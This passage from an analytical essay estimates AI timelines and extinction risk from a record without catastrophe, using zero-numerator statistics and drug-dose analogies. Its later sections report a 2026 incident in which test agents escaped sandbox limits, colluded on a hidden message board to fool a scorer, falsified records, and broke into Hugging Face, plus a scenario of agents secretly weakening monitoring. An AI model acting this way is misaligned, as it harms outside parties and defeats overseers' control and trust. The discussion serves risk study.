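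That gap is smaller than it looks, because a factor of 33 is only about five doublings, or 18 months at the recent rate. Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports more progress at lower success rates. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they completed 46% of those, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. So the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. Agents seem to be getting better at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at short ones, but a company needs reliable agents if it wants to replace its researchers.

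The cause of a slowdown determines how the timeline should change. If a chip shortage stops progress for a year and progress then resumes at its old pace, the July 2028 date in the earlier calculation moves to July 2029. If current methods are yielding smaller gains and each doubling now takes seven months, the date moves to early 2030, and more distant milestones are delayed even longer. The two cases look the same in the first months of a stall, so a forecaster who doesn't know the cause should assign some probability to each.

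A deliberate pause, like those of 2026, doesn't show that AI was never going to improve quickly, since progress might resume at its old rate as soon as the pause ends. Lifland and colleagues make their 2027 forecast "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown," so if governments stop development next spring and no superhuman researcher arrives, that won't show that the forecast was too fast.

### From a changed timeline to a changed risk

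If powerful AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it arrives, the flat scores in the forecaster's first calculation lower the estimated risk of a catastrophe by 2030 from 6% to 3.8%.

The risk over the whole future need not fall with it. Suppose for simplicity that powerful AI will arrive eventually, and that it has a 20% chance of causing catastrophe if it comes by 2030. The effect of the flat scores on this overall risk then depends on how dangerous a later arrival would be.

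| Chance of catastrophe if powerful AI comes after 2030 | Eventual risk before the flat scores | Eventual risk after |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.0% | 11.9% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 25% | 23.5% | 24.0% |

News that cuts the near-term risk by more than a third may raise or lower the eventual risk, but only by about one percentage point at most. People who disagree about whether a stall is good news may therefore agree about timelines but disagree about which row is right.

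The case for the first row is that safety work takes time. Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, meaning to make it reliably pursue what its developers intend. They also think China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model itself, if a company built one soon. Better alignment methods and security would make a later arrival less dangerous. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027, and he reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. On this view, a shorter timeline is worse because the danger comes sooner and people have less time to prepare for it.

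The case for the other rows is that other conditions change while research stalls. If companies go on building data centres, whoever finds the idea that ends the stall will have far more computing power to apply it with than they would today, and capabilities could then jump faster than safety researchers can follow. More companies and countries may also have caught up by then, which would make it harder for a cautious leader to slow down. Some safety research may need the dangerous systems themselves, or something close to them, in which case researchers would learn little from extra years with weaker models.

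A stall may also lead people to think they needn't use the extra time for safety. OpenAI reports that documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September 2026, which supports the first row. But the growth sped up significantly after the Hugging Face incident in July. If safety work depends more on alarming events than on how much time passes, a quiet stall that makes AI look harmless might produce less safety work than rapid, frightening progress over the same period. A delay that people choose because they are worried is more likely to lower the eventual risk than one caused by a shortage of chips.

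## How much does a record without catastrophe say about extinction risk from AI?

The timeline calculations assumed a level of danger from powerful AI, for example 20%, and estimated when such AI would arrive. We can check that assumption against the record so far. AI has not killed everyone, and since survival is ordinary evidence, this should lower the estimate of the danger. The size of the reduction depends more on which systems people were running than on how many years have passed.

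### Counting clean years

Surgeons have the same problem when a new operation has gone well every time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* warns them not to conclude that a technique is safe because it has caused no complications so far. It recommends a rule that the statistician Hanley described in 1983. If none of n patients had a given complication, we can be 95% confident that its probability is at most about 3/n.

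The rule approximates an exact formula. If the chance of extinction were r in every year, the chance of n years without it would be (1 − r)^n. The upper bound is the value of r at which this falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 53% a year if the record covers roughly the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT, and about 4% a year if it covers the seventy years since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name.

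The 53% figure is an upper bound on the yearly risk, not an estimate of it. If the yearly risk were above 53%, four years without a catastrophe would have had less than a 5% chance. A government that used 53% as its best guess would have to believe that humanity had a 5% chance of surviving the next four years, and the record gives no reason to believe that.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that bounds of this kind, adopted out of caution, can backfire when used in later forecasts or decisions. "It is better to be candid than conservative," they write, and they advise putting all available information into the prior. Priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions when there have been no events.

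The table below compares the bound with two estimates of the risk in the following year. The first uses a uniform prior, which treats every yearly risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and gives 1/(n + 2) after n clean years. The second, in the last column, is for someone whose other evidence had already put the risk at 1% and was worth as much as 98 clean years. It gives 1/(n + 100).

| Start of the count | Clean years | 95% upper bound | Next year's risk, uniform prior | Next year's risk, starting from 1% |
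|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth workshop, 1956 | 70 | 4.2% | 1.4% | 0.59% |
| Deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition, 2012 | 14 | 19% | 6.3% | 0.88% |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 | 53% | 17% | 0.96% |

With a uniform prior, starting the record in 1956 instead of 2022 divides the estimated risk by twelve. Someone who began at 1% hardly changes their estimate in any row, so anyone who disagrees with them has to question how they arrived at 1%.

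### Safe doses

The AI programs of 1956 could not have killed everyone, so the years when people ran them don't test whether AI can. Choosing a starting date for the record amounts to claiming that AI first became able to cause extinction then. If no system has been able to yet, the number of tested years is zero and the upper bound on the risk is 100%. The risk from natural hazards is easier to bound because asteroids are much the same now as they were 200,000 years ago, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues could use the whole history of our species.

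Scott Alexander's blog post *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (Astral Codex Ten) describes someone who takes increasing doses of a drug against a friend's advice. Doses of 100, 250 and 500 mg do no harm, so the person decides that the friend is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The friend had said each time only that the next dose might be unsafe, and Alexander argues that such a warning has not failed just because no harm has occurred yet.

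Suppose there was a 50% chance that the drug was harmless at any dose up to 2,000 mg, and a 10% chance each that it first became fatal at 100, 250, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 mg. After safe doses of 100, 250 and 500 mg, the chance that it is harmless has risen from 50% to 71%, but the chance that the next dose is fatal has also risen, from 10% to 14%. The person is right that the drug is safer than it first seemed, and the friend is right that the next dose is riskier than any before it. Similarly, as AI becomes more capable, a clean record can make AI as a whole look safer even though the next model is the most dangerous so far.

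A safe dose in this example rules out danger only at that dose and below. Weaker AI systems may be better evidence about stronger ones, because developers build both by similar methods. Suppose a class of systems is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 30% chance of catastrophe a year. Four years without a catastrophe lower the chance that the class is dangerous from 50% to 19%. If the next, more capable class is certain to be of the same kind, its chance of being dangerous is also 19%. That chance rises to 35% if there is only a 50% chance that the record carries over, and to 47% if there is a 10% chance.

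Some tendencies, such as cheating on tests, probably carry over from old models to new ones. Behaviour that depends on new abilities is harder to predict from old models. For example, if a system was unable to escape its operators' control, we can't tell from its record whether it would have done so given the ability.

Our lack of experience with superhuman systems is a separate problem from observer selection, which concerns who survives to see the record. An observer on Mars who had followed AI since 1956 would have no more experience of such systems than we have. The problem also arises when no lives are at stake. For example, a bank whose old software never lost a large sum has learned little about new software that can move money without approval. Thomas thinks the anthropic shadow is irrelevant to estimating risks, but accepts that we have little evidence about catastrophes from new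 technologies.

### Failed apocalypses

Some sceptics use a much longer record, which includes every prediction that the world would end. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming among the disasters people expected to destroy civilisation, with AI as the latest, and observes that the demand for apocalypses is much greater than the supply. Ryan Briggs made a related argument about religion: people have often predicted the end of the world, or its transformation by superhuman beings, and as far as anyone knows they have always been wrong.

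*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, by Cold Button Issues, appeals to the anthropic shadow in reply to Briggs. It argues that we can only find ourselves in a world that has not ended, so for all we know "doomsday preachers may be great at their job". A commenter objected with an example much like Thomas's barking dog, in which a coin landing heads can turn a blue tile red. The commenter could not see why we should correct for being alive but not for having a blue tile.

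The blogger replied by imagining an assassin who kills everyone about to get more heads than the coin's true average. Survivors who know about the assassin would have to correct their estimates of that average. If you tossed the coin 100 times, got 40 heads and lived, you would know that the true average was at least 40. But the correction is needed only because the assassin uses the coin's true bias to decide whom to kill. If the assassin killed everyone with more than 50 heads, whatever the bias, you would not need to correct an estimate based on your 40 heads. Disasters resemble the second assassin, because the deadliness of an eruption does not depend on how common eruptions are.

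In the same discussion the blogger settled on a milder claim, that failed predictions don't give "that much evidence" against future ones. How much they give depends on what the person predicted. Suppose one forecaster said in 2022 that AI had a 90% chance of killing everyone by the end of 2026, and another said 10% by then and 40% by 2040. Compared with a sceptic who said 0%, our surviving to the end of 2026 counts against the first forecaster by 10 to 1 and against the second by only 10 to 9, so treating both as simply wrong would discard most of the information in the record.

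Palladium's remark about supply and demand is a reason to give less weight to the mere fact that many people are afraid. If people would predict a technological apocalypse whether or not one was coming, their predictions are evidence of neither danger nor safety, and our estimate should stay where it was before we heard them. Briggs's main point, that fears about AI closely match messianic prophecies, works the same way. He thought well of a reply by Jason Wagner. On one reading of that reply, the risk is real but so strange that people fall back on familiar stories to describe it.

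A failed prediction of catastrophe is much stronger evidence when the conditions that were supposed to cause the catastrophe have occurred. Many people expected population growth to cause a global famine, but the world's population has more than doubled since the 1960s without one. The claim that a nuclear war would kill everyone has not been tested in this way. Decades without a nuclear war are evidence about how often such wars start, but not about what a large one would do. The claim that superhuman AI would kill everyone is also untested, because nobody has built such an AI.

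People who issue warnings can still be proved wrong under this standard, though it can seem too generous to them. In the drug example, a friend who says that 500 mg will kill is wrong if it doesn't, and one who says "not yet" after every dose should at least say which dose would change their mind. A reader of Astral Codex Ten complained that one of its essays started from the premise that we should ignore failed predictions about AI and worked backwards from there. That complaint would be fair if nothing could count against the friend.

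Sceptics can also test their own views. *My AI Predictions for 2027* forecasts that nothing particularly scary will happen by the end of that year, beyond the "hype-driven scariness" of 2025, and that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. METR's findings at Anthropic already cast doubt on the second forecast, and whether the first holds depends on how one judges the incidents of 2026. If both prove right, that will be some evidence about the systems of 2027, and less about later ones.

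### Near misses

A near miss is a dangerous incident that could have ended in disaster but did not. The yearly risk of disaster depends on how often dangerous incidents start and how likely each one is to end in disaster. A near miss should raise our estimate of how often they start and lower our estimate of how likely each one is to end in disaster.

Suppose five incidents have all ended safely, and that every chance of a fatal ending from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand. The chance that the next one is fatal is then:

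(0 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 1/7

The estimate falls from 50% to about 14%. The formula is the same as for clean years, and the result depends just as much on the prior. Someone who started at 1%, based on evidence equivalent to 98 earlier escapes, would now estimate 1 in 105.

Whether near misses should alarm or reassure people overall depends on how many they expected. Take someone with the uniform prior who expected five incidents a year. At the start, this person would have put the chance of at least one fatal incident in the year at 5/6, or 83%. After five escapes, the chance that five more all end safely is

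6/7 × 7/8 × 8/9 × 9/10 × 10/11 = 6/11

because each escape makes the next one more likely. The risk for the following year is therefore 5/11, or 45%, which is much lower than before. Someone else, with the same prior, expected one incident every ten years and so a risk of about 5% a year. If the five incidents lead this person to expect three in the following year, the risk rises to 1/3.

All of this assumes that the incidents could have been fatal. A bomb that falls from an aeroplane by accident and doesn't explode is evidence about its safety mechanism only if it was live. If one of five fallen bombs was live and the others were dummies, the chance that the next live one explodes is 1/3 on the uniform prior. If all five were dummies, the chance is still 1/2. It would be 1/7 only if all five had been live. But five fallen dummies do show that crews drop bombs by accident, which raises the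 probability that they will drop a live one.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly accessed real computer systems without authorisation. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that the July breach of Hugging Face remains the most severe case it has found among its own models.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an incident during a test of how well several models could attack software. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards for the test, and had tried to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. The agents got round both restrictions, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

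*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what three outside investigators found during six days of work at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary of the report that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The investigators found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

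In its technical report, OpenAI likewise calls the agents' actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test. Nearly all the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from a group that no OpenAI model had solved, and the agents seldom gave up. Some wrote in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, but carried on. They gained nothing by it because they had misunderstood how OpenAI scored the test.

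The damage was limited. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports Hugging Face's statement that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets with apparent links to such tests. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents could have killed everyone or had that goal. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as these agents did, and a rogue AI that has left its servers and is acting to evade human control.

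The breach could not have caused extinction, so surviving it is not evidence that incidents with AI tend to end well. The same problem can arise with a larger number of incidents. In November California sued OpenAI, and NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Starting from a uniform prior, surviving 80 incidents would leave a 1 in 82 chance that the next one is fatal, but that estimate is meaningless if none of the 80 could have been fatal.

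The number is better evidence about how often agents slip out of control. But IBTimes UK points out that it does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegation. Calculating a rate would also require the number of test runs, which could be enormous. OpenAI also searched its old records with better monitoring after July, which explains part of the rise in known incidents.

Still, losing control of agents is clearly not an isolated event. According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, the complaint also describes unauthorised access to foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. Anthropic and Meta have found that their own systems broke into places they should not have, and OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying that every major AI lab has identified the same problem.

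The companies seem less able to stop such incidents than one would guess from the mild outcomes. An OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what it meant. The company's security alert came on 19 July, six days after the main attack on Hugging Face ended. In September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent got out during a training run. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that nobody stopped the run for another two hours.

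### Should a mild first incident reassure us?

The economist Tyler Cowen seems to have thought that a record without catastrophe should make us less worried about extinction from AI, at least a little. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander compares this reasoning to that of a cancer patient who feels better about the diagnosis because the first symptom is a mild cough. The cough shouldn't reassure a patient who already knows that cancer gets worse. Alexander also uses the attack on Pearl Harbor as a comparison, where a first bomb that killed nobody would have been little evidence about the bombs to follow.

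Alexander is right that the two parts of the news are not equally strong evidence. Suppose someone who expects AI to become very dangerous gave a 90% chance that the first serious incident would be mild, while an optimist gave 99%. The mildness then favours the optimist by only 1.1 to 1. The attack by hundreds of agents on another company is far more surprising on the optimist's view. But the comparison with cancer assumes part of what Cowen and Alexander disagree about. Doctors know how cancer progresses because they have followed many patients, whereas nobody has watched AI develop from start to finish.

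Alexander also thinks that people who had read about AI risk should have expected something like this, so it should barely have changed their minds. Cotra, one of the investigators, did change hers. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that she had expected a handful of agents to have broken out separately, and had assumed they did so to get the test answers. She did not expect a large group whose members volunteered to fail their own tasks to help the others. Someone who expected agents to cheat can still learn a good deal from how many cooperated and for how long.

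### What the breach suggests about later systems

Cotra calls the incident a major warning shot. Compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, the agents' cooperation, ambition and willingness to deceive felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks another jump of that size could lead agents to try hard to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could then bring newer models into it and weaken the systems meant to catch them, while the company handed over more and more of its work. She expects agents to be able to take the first step, setting up such an operation, within about six months.

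A reader objected that most ways for AI to seize power, such as a robot coup or advanced nanotechnology, would not be available in six months. Another replied that Cotra's date applies only to the hidden operation, which fits the explanation she added to the post. The rest of her scenario depends on steps that the July agents did not attempt, and their likelihood is mostly a matter of judgement. The July evidence is much stronger for agents cooperating against their operators' wishes than for their being able to take over a company.

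It is also unclear how far one research model's behaviour in a test carries over to other systems. Alexander lists several mitigating factors, including that a model given a hacking test would naturally think of hacking. OpenAI says that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. But it expects many other companies' models, including ones anyone can download, to match these abilities soon, and some of their users will run them without such safeguards. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

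Cotra doubts that the next warning will be as clear, because future agents could hide their actions better and companies could play down what they find. Investigators found that agents had falsified parts of their own records in more than 7% of the transcripts they examined. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, and the falsifications that investigators saw were small and obvious, but Cotra notes that investigators might have missed more extensive ones.

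A clean record will be weaker evidence if agents get better at hiding. Cotra's six months end around the end of February 2027. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that agents will have set up a hidden operation at some company by then, and a 90% chance that the public would hear of it if they had. If no news comes, the probability of a hidden operation falls to 9%. If agents have become good enough at hiding that the public would hear of it only 30% of the time, the probability falls only to 41%.
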